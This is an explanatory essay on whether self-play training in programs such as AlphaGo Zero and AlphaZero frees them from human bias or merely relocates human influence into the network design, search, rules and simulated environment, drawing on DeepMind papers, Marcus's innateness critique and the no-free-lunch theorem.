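# Does self-play training remove human bias, or move it into the network and the simulated environment?

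## Self-play training and the claim that it needs no human knowledge

Self-play is a machine learning method in which a program trains by playing against copies of itself. In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from data or experience, so programmers don't have to specify it rule by rule. The best-known examples of self-play are AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The London company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) built both in 2017.

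Most other prominent AI systems are first trained on records of human behaviour. The large language models behind chatbots, for instance, first learn to continue text that people wrote. A self-play program produces its own training data by playing against itself. Advocates of the method infer that such a program can go beyond the limits of human knowledge and avoid human mistakes and habits. Critics reply that people still design the program and the world in which it plays, so human influence has only moved elsewhere. Judging between these views requires knowing how the training works and where people make decisions in it.

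### Reinforcement learning

Self-play is usually a form of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program that acts is the agent. The simulated world in which it acts, with its rules, its starting states and its reward, is the environment. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard cycle. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action; the environment passes into a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training changes the policy so as to raise the expected total

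E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

In a board game, nearly every term in this sum is zero. The only reward comes after the last move, as a single number for a win, loss or draw. The learner has to work out from that number which of perhaps a hundred earlier moves deserved the credit. Nobody shows it the right move. In supervised learning, by contrast, the program is given a position and the move an expert played there, and learns to reproduce the expert's choice.

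A two-player game also needs an opponent, and self-play supplies one. Zhang and colleagues define it as training in which an agent interacts with copies or past versions of itself. This is useful in practice because the opponent is always near the learner's own level. A beginner who played only masters would lose every game and learn little, while one who played only beginners would soon stop improving.

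### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero is the clearest case because the same procedure was used for three games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop that starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters and written as θ. The network takes in a board position and outputs p, a list of probabilities over the possible moves, and v, a number from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win) that estimates how the game will end. Before training, the parameters are random, so both outputs are useless.

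Tree search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies. In the older design, a search function looks ahead and an evaluation function scores each position. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way. Programs of this type try to examine every move, because one that looks harmless may hide an attack. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, instead samples lines of play, following some and deliberately skipping others.

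AlphaZero's network guides the sampling. The program plays out a series of simulated games from the current position. At each position in these games, it favours moves that it has rarely tried, that have a high probability in p, and that led to good values earlier. When the search ends, it converts the number of times it tried each move from the current position into a second list of probabilities, π.

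The method depends on π being better than p. The network produces p before any search, and the search refines it into π. Suppose p gives a capture a probability of one half. The search follows the capture, reaches positions a few moves later where v is low, and turns to other moves. The capture ends up with a low probability in π. This selectiveness greatly reduces the number of positions the search has to examine. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program of the time. They call this "arguably a more 'human-like' approach to search", although AlphaZero learned without human games.

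The program chooses its move according to π, does the same for the other side with the same network, and carries on until the game ends. The rules then fix the score z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training uses the positions from such games, and with each position the search result π and the final score z. An algorithm called gradient descent shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces a measure of error, the loss:

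l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared difference between the game's result, z, and the network's estimate, v. If the network gave a position a value of 0.5, the term is 0.25 if the player won and 2.25 if the player lost. Training to reduce this term over many games moves v towards the average result from similar positions.

The term −π·log p, called cross-entropy, measures how far the network's move probabilities before the search, p, are from those the search produces, π. It is the negative sum, over all legal moves, of each move's probability in π times the natural logarithm of its probability in p. In a position with three legal moves, if p is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and π is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the term is about 1.19. If p equalled π, it would be about 0.64, its minimum for that π. Minimising the term trains the network to predict the search's result without running the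 search.

The term c‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a constant c. It penalizes large parameters, which is a common way to keep a network from fitting chance patterns in its data.

The updated network then plays the next games. Its initial estimates are now better, so a search that starts from them produces better results, which become the new training targets. Silver and colleagues ran this for 700,000 training steps on batches of 4,096 positions, close to three billion samples for each type of game. They used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games and 64 newer-generation chips to train the network.

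A network that starts with random numbers can learn something useful because the rules of the game supply outside information. Even two players who move at random eventually finish a game, and the score of a finished game is exact. The network can first learn to judge positions close to the end, where the search reaches real results, and the search can then use those judgements from earlier positions. No human game appears in any of the three terms of the loss, because z comes from the rules, π comes from the search, and θ belongs to the network. But people did choose the form of the loss, the size of c and the value of a draw.

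### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

On 15 March 2016, in Seoul, DeepMind's program AlphaGo completed a 4–1 win over Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Plaat recalls that experts had thought such a result at least ten years away. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the successor, that the earlier versions, including the one that beat Lee, first trained on thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals, then went on to improve. These versions also relied on a few features of the position that engineers had chosen by hand, on two separate networks (one to choose moves, one to predict the winner) and on "rollouts", fast random games that help to judge a position.

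AlphaGo Zero dropped all of that. It took only the black and white stones as input, used a single network, and started from random play. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and Hassabis attributed its strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", a phrase often repeated since. They said it could instead learn tabula rasa, from a blank slate, with itself as the teacher, and that it worked through thousands of years of human Go knowledge in days before finding unconventional moves of its own.

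AlphaZero, later in 2017, extended the approach to chess and shogi and removed some features that suited only Go. Because a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected, AlphaGo Zero had turned each position it played into eight training positions. Chess lacks this symmetry, since pawns move only forward, and AlphaZero did not use the technique for any game. It also generated its games with its latest parameters, whereas AlphaGo Zero had used the strongest version so far and replaced it only when a newer version won 55 per cent of their games. Analysis of AlphaZero's chess games showed that during training it independently discovered the twelve openings that human players use most, and played them often, a result that either side of the dispute might cite.

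Silver and Hassabis described a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance "with no human input", and presented AlphaGo Zero as a significant step towards it. Silver and colleagues made the narrower claim that AlphaZero had no domain knowledge except the rules of the game. Human input includes every design choice as well as human examples, and AlphaZero's designers supplied a good deal of it. They encoded the board as a stack of grids and gave each possible move a place in the output. They took the network's architecture, meaning its fixed structure rather than its learned parameters, from previous work on Go. They kept the search settings that the AlphaGo Zero team had tuned, and they scaled the random noise that makes the program explore according to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

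Silver and colleagues state all this openly. They seem to use "tabula rasa" to describe the parameters, which start out random, and not the design around them. The system also uses the rules for more than scoring games. The network starts with no knowledge of Go, but the search cannot look one move ahead unless it is given the legal moves and the conditions for winning.

### The claim since 2025

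For some years after AlphaZero, the field moved away from self-play and towards language models that learn from enormous quantities of human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that it should turn back. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning who supervised Silver's doctorate, had made a related case in a short 2019 essay on what he called the "bitter lesson". As the AI news site The Decoder summarises it, the largest advances in AI have come from heavy computing with little built-in knowledge, and researchers who force their own intuitions into their algorithms lose out in the end.

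The 2025 essay makes several arguments, and they are not equally strong. The simplest is that the supply of useful human data is limited. Imitating people can make a system competent at what people already do, but human data doesn't contain proofs that nobody has found, and Silver and Sutton expect the best human sources to run out soon. They propose training on experience, which is data that an agent generates by acting and which improves as the agent improves.

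Developers commonly train language models on the judgements of human raters, who decide whether an answer is good before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and think it limits the agent, which cannot learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards, measured in the environment after the event. For example, a person who eats a cake and reports that it was good provides a grounded signal, while an expert who approves the recipe after only reading it is prejudging. The distinction is useful, but people still influence a grounded reward. In the essay's example, a user asks for better fitness, and a reward function turns that wish into some combination of heart rate, sleep and steps. A person, or a system that people trained, has to choose the combination. Silver and Sutton allow for this by having user feedback correct the reward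 function over time, and they remark that experience and human data "are not exact opposites".

Their argument closest to the question of bias is that an agent that learns from human thought may inherit its flawed assumptions. An agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits in things; on that of 1,000 years ago, by the will of God; and on that of 300 years ago, by Newtonian mechanics. People moved from one stage to the next through contact with the world, by making hypotheses, running experiments and correcting their ideas. Without such contact, they write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

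This argument is persuasive for physics, where ideas can be tested against the world. It gives less support to the idea that self-play in a simulation would be enough, which Silver and Sutton do not claim. They observe that the agents that mastered board games and video games never moved from simulation, with its closed problems and exact rewards, to open-ended reality. Their leading recent example, AlphaProof, also relied partly on human work. This DeepMind system, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with roughly a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians, then generated about a hundred million more by reinforcement learning.

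Silver has since started a company to pursue the idea. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes his stated aim of an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". By superintelligence he means AI that surpasses people in every meaningful way. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first major funding), according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. It signed a computing deal with Google Cloud in June, when it had no product, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. In September it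 hired six senior people as "cofounders", four of them Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind. It confirmed the hires but declined to comment further.

The fullest descriptions of the plan come from its investors. Sequoia Capital's *Ineffable Intelligence* describes a "superlearner" that discovers everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs "without relying on human data". In *The Superlearner*, Index Ventures also hopes it will rediscover language, science and mathematics before going beyond them. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia's announcement of its investment, Huang and Lin rule out pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, which uses a very large body of mostly human text. The agent is instead to learn in a world built to teach it.

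This goes further in avoiding human examples than the essay, in which Silver and Sutton accepted that AlphaProof began with human proofs. It also fits a little awkwardly with their reasoning, because they expected real-world evidence to correct inherited errors, whereas a simulated world contains what its builders put there or arranged for it to generate. A sufficiently rich simulation might still surprise its builders, as the rules of Go have surprised players for centuries, and the company may intend to connect its agents to the real world later. Its backers' announcements describe ambitions and do not settle the point.

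Kahn's short definition of reinforcement learning, the method underlying self-play, is that a model learns by trial and error to maximise a reward set by its trainer, so the definition already includes a human role. Critics of the "no human knowledge" claim, among them the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, ask who designed the simulation and the learner.

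## What "bias" means, and the argument that human input only moves

Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on what they mean by bias. Machine learning researchers use the word in several ways, and it is easy to prove a point about one kind and then draw a conclusion about another.

### Human bias, inductive bias and neutral choices

Human bias is a human habit, belief or convention that shapes what a system learns even though the task does not require it. One example is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. It placed a stone on the fifth line, farther from the edge than strong players usually played at that stage of a game. Google DeepMind puts the chance of the move being used at 1 in 10,000. People also avoid moves because they are bad, but this one turned out to be good and nothing in the rules of Go discourages it, so the players' reluctance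 was a habit. A program that only imitated them would have learned that reluctance along with their skill.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another when both fit its data. AlphaZero's convolutional network applies the same small filters at every point on the board. If training adjusts a filter to detect a stone that is about to be captured, the network can detect that pattern everywhere, including places where it never came up in training. A network with separate parameters for every point could fit the same games equally well but learn nothing about the pattern in those places. The difference in how the two networks generalise comes from their structure, since both fit the same games.

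A neutral design choice makes no difference to what the system learns. AlphaZero's network for Go has 362 move outputs, one for each of the 19 × 19 points and one for passing, and its designers had to decide which output stands for which point. Numbering the points from the bottom right instead of the top left would have produced an equally good program, because the parameters start out random and no output is initially tied to a particular point. Silver and colleagues tried a less trivial change in chess and shogi, listing the possible moves in one long row instead of arranging them in grids. The final result was almost identical, although training was slightly slower.

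Neither statistical bias (a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value) nor prejudice against social groups plays any part in this dispute.

The same design choice can be both a human bias and an inductive bias. If a designer built a mistaken belief about Go into the network, the network would generalise according to that belief. The critics' case depends on how often something like this happens.

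### The relocation argument

Set out as an argument, the critics' claim that self-play only moves human bias from the examples into the design has four premises:

1. People choose the network, the search, the reward and the rules.
2. These choices shape what the program learns.
3. The choices express human beliefs about the task.
4. Their influence is comparable to that of the human examples they replace.

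If all four premises are true, human bias has only moved. The word "only" makes this a strong conclusion, and it fails if any premise is false. If people chose nothing, there would be no human choices for the bias to move into. If their choices did not affect learning, those choices would be neutral, like the numbering of the outputs. If the choices affected learning but expressed no belief about Go, the program would have an inductive bias but not a human one. And if they expressed human beliefs but mattered far less than the human games had, self-play would have removed most of the human bias, and its advocates could happily accept the remainder.

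The premise about beliefs is ambiguous. On a loose reading, it is hard to deny, because whoever types in the rules of Go believes that those are the rules. But a program can't play Go without the rules, so a belief like this isn't a human bias under the definition above. The loose reading therefore supports only the conclusion that human input remains, which nobody disputes. To show that human bias remains, a critic has to find beliefs in the design that the task does not require.

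The word "moves" is also odd, because AlphaGo already had a neural network, a tree search and the rules of Go while it was still learning from human games. When DeepMind stopped using those games, it also removed the hand-chosen features and the rollouts, which made the design simpler. No one transferred beliefs from the game records into the code. Critics can reasonably say that the program depended more heavily on its design once it had no human games to learn from. Experiments can test this claim about the design's influence.

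A substitution test can check whether a human choice biases a program: change that one choice, retrain the program, and compare what the two versions learn. If they learn the same things, the choice was neutral. If the retrained program has lost a habit that the original shared with human players, the choice was a source of human bias. If it plays just as well but in a different style, the choice selected among equally good ways to play. If both versions make the same mistakes, and no human player would make them, something other than that choice caused them.

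Retraining matters here because removing a part from a finished program shows only how much the program relies on that part during play. In DeepMind's own tests, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played the move its network favoured, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The finished program therefore relies heavily on search. But its network had already spent weeks learning from search results, so we can't tell from this comparison what it would have learned without them.

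The experiment with the list of moves does meet the standard, in a small way, because Silver and colleagues changed the encoding and trained again. But the "almost identical" result probably means almost identical strength, and two programs of equal strength can still play differently.

### What AlphaZero's designers supplied

The best evidence that people chose a great deal comes from the people who did the choosing. Silver and colleagues list five kinds of domain knowledge in AlphaZero and state that it used no others:

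1. *The grid.* The position enters the network as a stack of grids the size of the board, and the structure of the network matches them. Go takes 17 grids: eight for each player's stones, covering the current position and the seven before it, and one for the colour of the player to move. Chess takes 119.
2. *The rules, in the search.* The search uses them to work out the position after each move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it.
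3. *The rules, in the encoding.* Some of the chess inputs record castling rights, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress. The outputs follow the way pieces move. For each of the 64 squares, there are 56 moves in straight lines (up to seven squares in eight directions), eight knight moves and nine ways to promote a pawn to something other than a queen, which makes 4,672 in all.
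4. *The typical number of legal moves.* The exploration noise depends on it, with a parameter of 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, where a player has far more moves to choose from.
5. *A limit on length.* Chess and shogi games that ran past a maximum, based on the typical length of a game, counted as draws. The program stopped overlong Go games and scored them under the Tromp–Taylor rules, a formal version of Go scoring that a computer can apply to any position.

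This establishes the premise that people make the choices. The list could even be longer, since it omits the tree search, the loss and the decision to use a convolutional network. Silver and colleagues seem to count as domain knowledge only what somebody would have to replace before the program could learn a different game. Tree search was used for all three games, so it doesn't count by that standard. A critic who cares about every kind of human input can fairly treat the five items as a minimum.

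The list is much weaker as evidence of human bias. Most of it restates the rules, and a program can't play chess without knowing rules such as how a knight moves. The noise follows from counting legal moves. The limit on game length is closer to a human habit, because the rules of chess contain no such cut-off and the typical length of a game depends on how it is played. The eight positions of history are a mixed case. Go forbids certain repetitions, so the network needs some record of past positions to tell which moves are legal, but the rules don't require eight.

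In the remaining case, the grid and the network that goes with it, the designers openly relied on a view about the task. Silver and colleagues explain that a convolutional network suits Go because the rules are the same all over the board and depend on a group's liberties, the empty points next to its stones, which a small local filter can detect. They thought the same network "less innately suited" to chess and shogi because a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank, castling differs on the two sides of the board, and a queen can cross the whole board in a single move.

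AlphaZero used a network structure whose built-in assumptions fit chess rather badly. Even so, after 44 million games of training, it played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It had become stronger than an engine that contained decades of expert chess knowledge, so that much training seems able to make up for a poor fit. But a win–loss record can't show whether the structure still affects how the program plays.

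### Marcus against the blank slate

The fullest early criticism of DeepMind's claims came from the psychology of innateness, the study of what people and animals know or can do before any learning. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes any mind, natural or artificial, by a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats for representing things, k for innate knowledge, and e for experience. A true blank slate would have r and k at zero and a close to zero, perhaps just one operation that adjusts parameters in response to reward. It would have to get everything else from experience.

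Marcus then asks where DeepMind's AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero fall. (He calls them collectively "AlphaStar", a name DeepMind later gave to a different program, which plays the video game StarCraft.) None of the first three quantities is zero for these programs. Programmers wrote the tree search, which is partly an algorithm and partly a format, and self-play could not have produced or removed it. They also supplied the convolutional layers, the board and the rules. Marcus says he would be astonished if DeepMind could match its results in comparable training time without convolution or something that served a similar function. Later experiments with other architectures bear on this prediction.

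He also points out that most of the people behind AlphaGo Zero knew Go well, and that one of them, Fan Hui, had been European champion. This is weaker evidence, because a team can know a game well and still keep its opinions out of the program. The team's knowledge counts only where someone can trace it to a particular choice.

One of Marcus's examples can also be used against his argument. He reasonably counts the symmetry of Go, which AlphaGo Zero used, as human knowledge, and argues that leaving it out for chess, where it would do harm, took human knowledge too. But DeepMind also left it out when AlphaZero played Go, where it was true and useful, and AlphaZero still won 60 of its 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The match shows that DeepMind could remove a piece of correct human knowledge and still end up with a stronger player, though it does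 not isolate the effect of symmetry, because the two programs differed in other ways.

Marcus compares AlphaGo with an older DeepMind system, a 2015 agent that learned to play Atari video games. He observes that this agent was nearer to a blank slate than the Go programs that followed. It received no game rules, only the pixels on the screen, the score, and the possible moves of a joystick and fire button. It had no method for multiplying its data to suit a particular game and, most importantly, no tree search. Marcus thinks such an agent probably could not have learned Go to the highest level. If so, AlphaGo owed part of its strength to the additional structure that people had built into it.

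That seems right, but the comparison is loose, because the two systems differ in many respects at once and play different kinds of game. Marcus himself notes that the Atari games mostly involved short-term tactics for a single player, where looking ahead would have helped little. He suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari agent on Go, failed, and did not report it, but he has no evidence. The Atari agent also had some built-in structure, since it too used convolution.

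Marcus makes a strong case that "tabula rasa" is false if taken literally. He favours built-in structure and wants AI researchers to use more of it, so he isn't complaining about hidden human bias. He calls the success of the Go programs an illustration "of the power of building in the right stuff to begin with", meaning machinery that suits the problem. He also doubts that people are born with anything like Monte Carlo tree search, and is sure that they are not born with the rules of Go, which means that some of what DeepMind built in isn't human in the relevant sense. A critic can therefore cite Marcus as good support for the premises that people make the choices and that the choices matter, but will find very little in the paper to support the premise that the choices express dispensable human beliefs.

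Marcus considers it indisputable that DeepMind removed less human knowledge than it claimed. He thinks the case is weaker for his other claim, that building in more knowledge improves results, because as far as he knows nobody has searched systematically for the kinds of knowledge that help across many problems. He respects DeepMind's method of repeatedly removing built-in machinery to see what still worked, but objects that success on a narrow class of tasks is evidence only about that class. For AlphaZero, that class is two-player games with no chance or hidden information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

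Other researchers wanted far less built in. In October 2017, Marcus debated Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and proposed ten things that an AI system might need from the start, such as representations of objects, causality and places. LeCun replied that none of them had to be innate. Marcus points out that LeCun's most famous work, on convolutional networks, began in 1989 from the opposite premise, that a system cannot generalise well on real problems unless someone builds in prior knowledge of the task. LeCun's two positions are easier to reconcile than Marcus allows, because a researcher can want very little built in and still accept that building in nothing is impossible.

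### Why every learner has an inductive bias

Mitchell (1980) argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that a learner with no preference among the hypotheses that fit its data has no basis for predicting a new case.

A learner might have to answer a yes-or-no question about a board position from three bits, each recording whether a particular point holds a stone. There are 2³ = 8 possible inputs. A function assigns yes or no to every input, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Each new answer the learner observes rules out half of the remaining functions. After five answers, 8 functions remain, one for each way of filling in the three missing answers. For any unseen input, four of these functions give yes and four give no, so the learner has no reason to prefer either answer, even though it has seen more than half of the inputs.

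To get further, it needs a preference among functions. Here are five observations and two simple rules that both fit them:

| Input | Observed answer | Rule A: yes if the first bit is 1 | Rule B: yes if the first bit is 1 and the second is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no |
| 001 | no | no | no |
| 010 | no | no | no |
| 100 | yes | yes | yes |
| 101 | yes | yes | yes |
| 011 | unseen | no | no |
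| 110 | unseen | yes | no |
| 111 | unseen | yes | no |

A learner that favours rules about a single bit will choose rule A, and one that favours rules with the fewest yes answers will choose rule B. The two rules agree on every observed case and disagree on two of the three remaining cases, so the data can't determine which is right.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. He measured performance only on inputs outside the training data. Loosely speaking, he found that for any two learning algorithms, there are as many target functions on which the first does better as on which the second does. In the three-bit example, if all eight remaining functions are equally likely, every method of guessing gets an average of one and a half of the three unseen answers right. Wolpert's own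 example is cross-validation, a standard way to choose among learning methods, which holds back some of the data and picks the method that predicts it best. Picking the method that predicts it worst does equally well on average over all possible targets.

*Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), a blog post on the misuse of the result, argues that the theorem roughly amounts to the statement that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions, not that no single model can be best at everything, as people often take it to mean. The need for assumptions is what matters for self-play. *No Free Lunch Theorems*, a website about the result, notes that it applies to noise-free data when error is measured by the rate of wrong classifications. AlphaZero's value estimate uses squared error, and Wolpert acknowledges that some algorithms do have a built-in advantage under that measure. If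 wins (+1) and losses (−1) are equally likely, a learner that always guesses 0 has an average squared error of 1, while one that always guesses a win has an average of 2. This advantage comes from guessing cautiously and doesn't help the learner tell a good position from a bad one.

The theorem also weights every possible target equally, and nearly all of those targets have no pattern. The rules of Go do produce patterns, because neighbouring stones affect each other and most of the board works the same way. Some inductive biases are therefore much better for Go than others.

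A board game also differs from the three-bit example in that its rules determine the correct value of every position, so a computer with unlimited time could search every line of play to the end and never need to generalise. AlphaZero needs an inductive bias because Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and AlphaZero's training used fewer than three billion samples. After the opening, almost every position is new, so the network has to estimate its value from similar positions, and the network determines which positions count as similar.

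So a practical self-play program must have an inductive bias, but that bias need not be a human one, even though people built the program. The three-bit example shows why. If we shuffle the 256 functions once and have the learner always choose the first one that fits its data, it makes a prediction for every unseen case. Its inductive bias is fully definite, yet nobody's beliefs about the problem went into it. Designers don't work this way because such a learner would do very badly on most problems worth solving.

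Real systems contain milder cases of the same thing. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, observe that many different settings of a network's parameters usually fit the training data equally well, and that designers can influence which one training reaches through the architecture, penalties in the loss, or the optimisation method. Some of the resulting preferences are implicit and unintended. Gradient descent, for instance, tends to favour some solutions over others, but DeepMind adopted it for reasons unrelated to any theory about Go. Even some deliberate settings owe little to opinion. The numbers that control AlphaGo Zero's search came from Bayesian optimisation, an automatic procedure that tries settings and uses the results to decide which to try next.

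A critic can answer that people still decided which designs to keep. Researchers try many and keep those that work, so an unintended preference may survive because somebody liked the outcome. This is a fair point, but its weight depends on what "work" means. In Go, it means winning games, and selecting for wins favours whatever suits the rules, whether or not it resembles human play. Where people judge the results by taste, the same process could let a good deal of human bias back in.

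### Counting the information

The remaining premise is that the design choices have an influence comparable to that of the examples they replace. A rough way to assess this is to count how much information people supplied as design choices and how much as examples.

AlphaGo's human training data came to about 29 million positions from around 160,000 games between strong players. In each position, the record shows which move the player chose. Picking one option from 256 takes 8 bits, since 2⁸ = 256, and a Go player typically has a couple of hundred legal moves, so 8 bits a move is about right. That gives

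29,000,000 × 8 bits = 232,000,000 bits, or about 29 megabytes.

A program that implements the rules of Go fits into a few kilobytes. If it takes four kilobytes, the human games take up about 7,000 times as much space.

The figure for the games is too high, because expert moves are partly predictable and so carry less information. At 2 bits a move, the total falls to about 7 megabytes. The figure for the design is too low, because people also wrote the network, the search and the training procedure. But even with a generous 100 kilobytes for all of that, the games contain about 70 times as much information. No plausible adjustment would make the two amounts equal. By this measure, dropping the human games removed nearly all of the information that people had supplied, so the argument that human input only moves fails.

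This conclusion is flawed because bits measure the size of human input, not its influence. Swapping the signs of AlphaZero's scores for a win and a loss would change only one bit, but the program would then train itself to lose. AlphaGo would probably have played much as before if a thousand of its human games had been deleted, which is about 180 kilobytes by the same count.

Design choices can also substitute for data. Goyal and Bengio describe built-in structure as "training data in disguise" and think that some kinds may be worth exponentially more data. As a modest example from Go, a few lines of code that treat rotated and reflected positions as equivalent would turn AlphaGo's 29 million positions into 232 million. Convolution goes further, since whatever a filter learns at one point on the board becomes available at all the others. Goyal and Bengio add that the advantage of such structure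 may shrink when data is very plentiful, and that its imperfections are then most apparent. Self-play can generate data for as long as computing power is available, so the designers' assumptions might help less there, and any wrong ones would limit the program most.

A more radical objection to counting is that, in a sense, people supplied everything in AlphaZero except chance. Its training data came entirely from its own code and random numbers, so anyone with the code, the same random numbers and an exact record of how the computers ran could reproduce every parameter of the finished network. But by the same reasoning, Euclid supplied every theorem that follows from his axioms, including those nobody proved for another two thousand years. It seems more sensible to say that people supplied the starting point and the program worked out consequences that none of them knew.

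A design choice can also have a large influence on a program without adding human bias. The sign of the reward probably affects AlphaZero more than any other single bit, yet it reflects no human belief about how to play Go beyond the aim of winning. A choice supports the claim that human bias has only moved only if it makes a large difference to what the program learns and reflects a belief that the game does not require. Counting bits can't identify such a choice, so researchers have to train the program with and without the human games, and then change the parts of the design one at a time.

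## What changed when human games were left out

In 2017, while developing AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's researchers trained two networks with the same architecture. One learned from self-play, and the other learned to predict each move and the eventual winner in recorded games between strong human players. A large difference between the two therefore has to come from the training.

### Imitation and self-play on the same network

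*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a book on how game-playing programs work, reports that the human-trained network improved very quickly and was well ahead at first, since the self-play network had started from random moves. The self-play network overtook it after about 20 hours of training. The human-trained network levelled off after about 40 hours at a rating of roughly 3,500. The self-play network ended up some 500 points higher, a gap at which the stronger player wins about 19 games in 20.

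The researchers also tested both networks on recorded human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting the winner for about the first 15 hours of training, after which the self-play network was better. The human-trained network was better at predicting the players' next moves throughout.

That combination is hard to explain unless the human-trained network had learned human habits along with human skill. In some positions, most strong players choose a move that is slightly worse than an alternative. A network trained to predict them lowers its error by giving that move a high probability, even if the move tends to lose. In other positions, several moves are equally good but players have settled on one, and imitation reproduces that human bias too. Self-play doesn't reward the network for agreeing with people.

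The experiment is confounded because the two networks differed in more than the source of their games. DeepMind had about 160,000 human games, while AlphaGo Zero produced about 29 million games in its longest run. The training targets also differed, since a human record contains one move for each position, whereas self-play supplies π, a search-refined probability for every legal move. A network trained on millions of human games, with every move analysed that thoroughly, might have done much better. The result shows that imitating the available records was limiting, but not how much of the limit came from human habits and how much from having too few games with too little information in each.

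A program that starts by learning from human games can also move beyond imitation through self-play. The original AlphaGo, which DeepMind built before it stopped using human games, trained its move-choosing network on those games and then had it play against its own earlier versions. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), a survey of game-playing systems, reports that the improved network won 80 per cent of its games against the human-trained version it started from.

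The matches between complete programs are consistent with this. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. The 100–0 match followed at 72 hours. A later version, Master, which had also started from human games, was a much harder opponent. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 rating points.

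Master was also far stronger than any human player and, as Silver and Hassabis note, had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. So starting with human games did not limit a program to human level, provided that it then played against itself. The human games may have held Master back somewhat, but Master also used hand-chosen features of the position, so we can't attribute the whole 360 points to the games. The phrase "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge" fairly describes AlphaGo Zero, but it also largely applies to Master.

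### Habits that the program found and dropped

AlphaGo Zero's games are better evidence of its habits than its playing strength, which is a crude measure. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, it had learned the fundamentals that Go teachers explain: which groups of stones can avoid capture, how stones exert influence at a distance, and how to secure territory. At 70 hours, it played a balanced game with several battles, which White won by half a point.

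The researchers also tracked AlphaGo Zero's joseki, the standard corner sequences that strong players consider fair to both sides. After 10 hours of training, the program preferred a weak corner move. At 47 hours, it most often played a 3–3 invasion sequence, in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point three lines from each edge. Professionals commonly play this sequence too. Later in training, the program found a new variation and came to prefer it. Plaat remarks that human players are reminded of when they discovered these joseki themselves.

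The effect of leaving out human games is visible in one habit: the program took up the professional sequence and later dropped it. It could not have copied the sequence from professionals, because it was trained without human games. It presumably dropped the sequence because the new variation led to more wins, although how often a program plays a sequence can't prove that the replacement is better. Training a network to predict professionals' moves would have favored the old sequence for as long as professionals kept playing it.

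### Why self-play rediscovers human ideas

It is a little puzzling that the program went through human ideas at all, and that AlphaZero rediscovered the twelve most popular chess openings. Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero play 100 games against Stockfish from each opening, half with each colour. It won 242 and lost 5 of its 600 games as White, and won 48 and lost 19 of its 600 games as Black. The rest were draws.

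AlphaZero could clearly play these positions well, but the overlap with human taste is less remarkable than it sounds, because each opening on the list is only one to six single moves long. The English Opening, for instance, is just a pawn move to c4, one of 20 possible first moves. The researchers also started from a list of human favourites, so their comparison would miss any openings that AlphaZero often played but people neglect.

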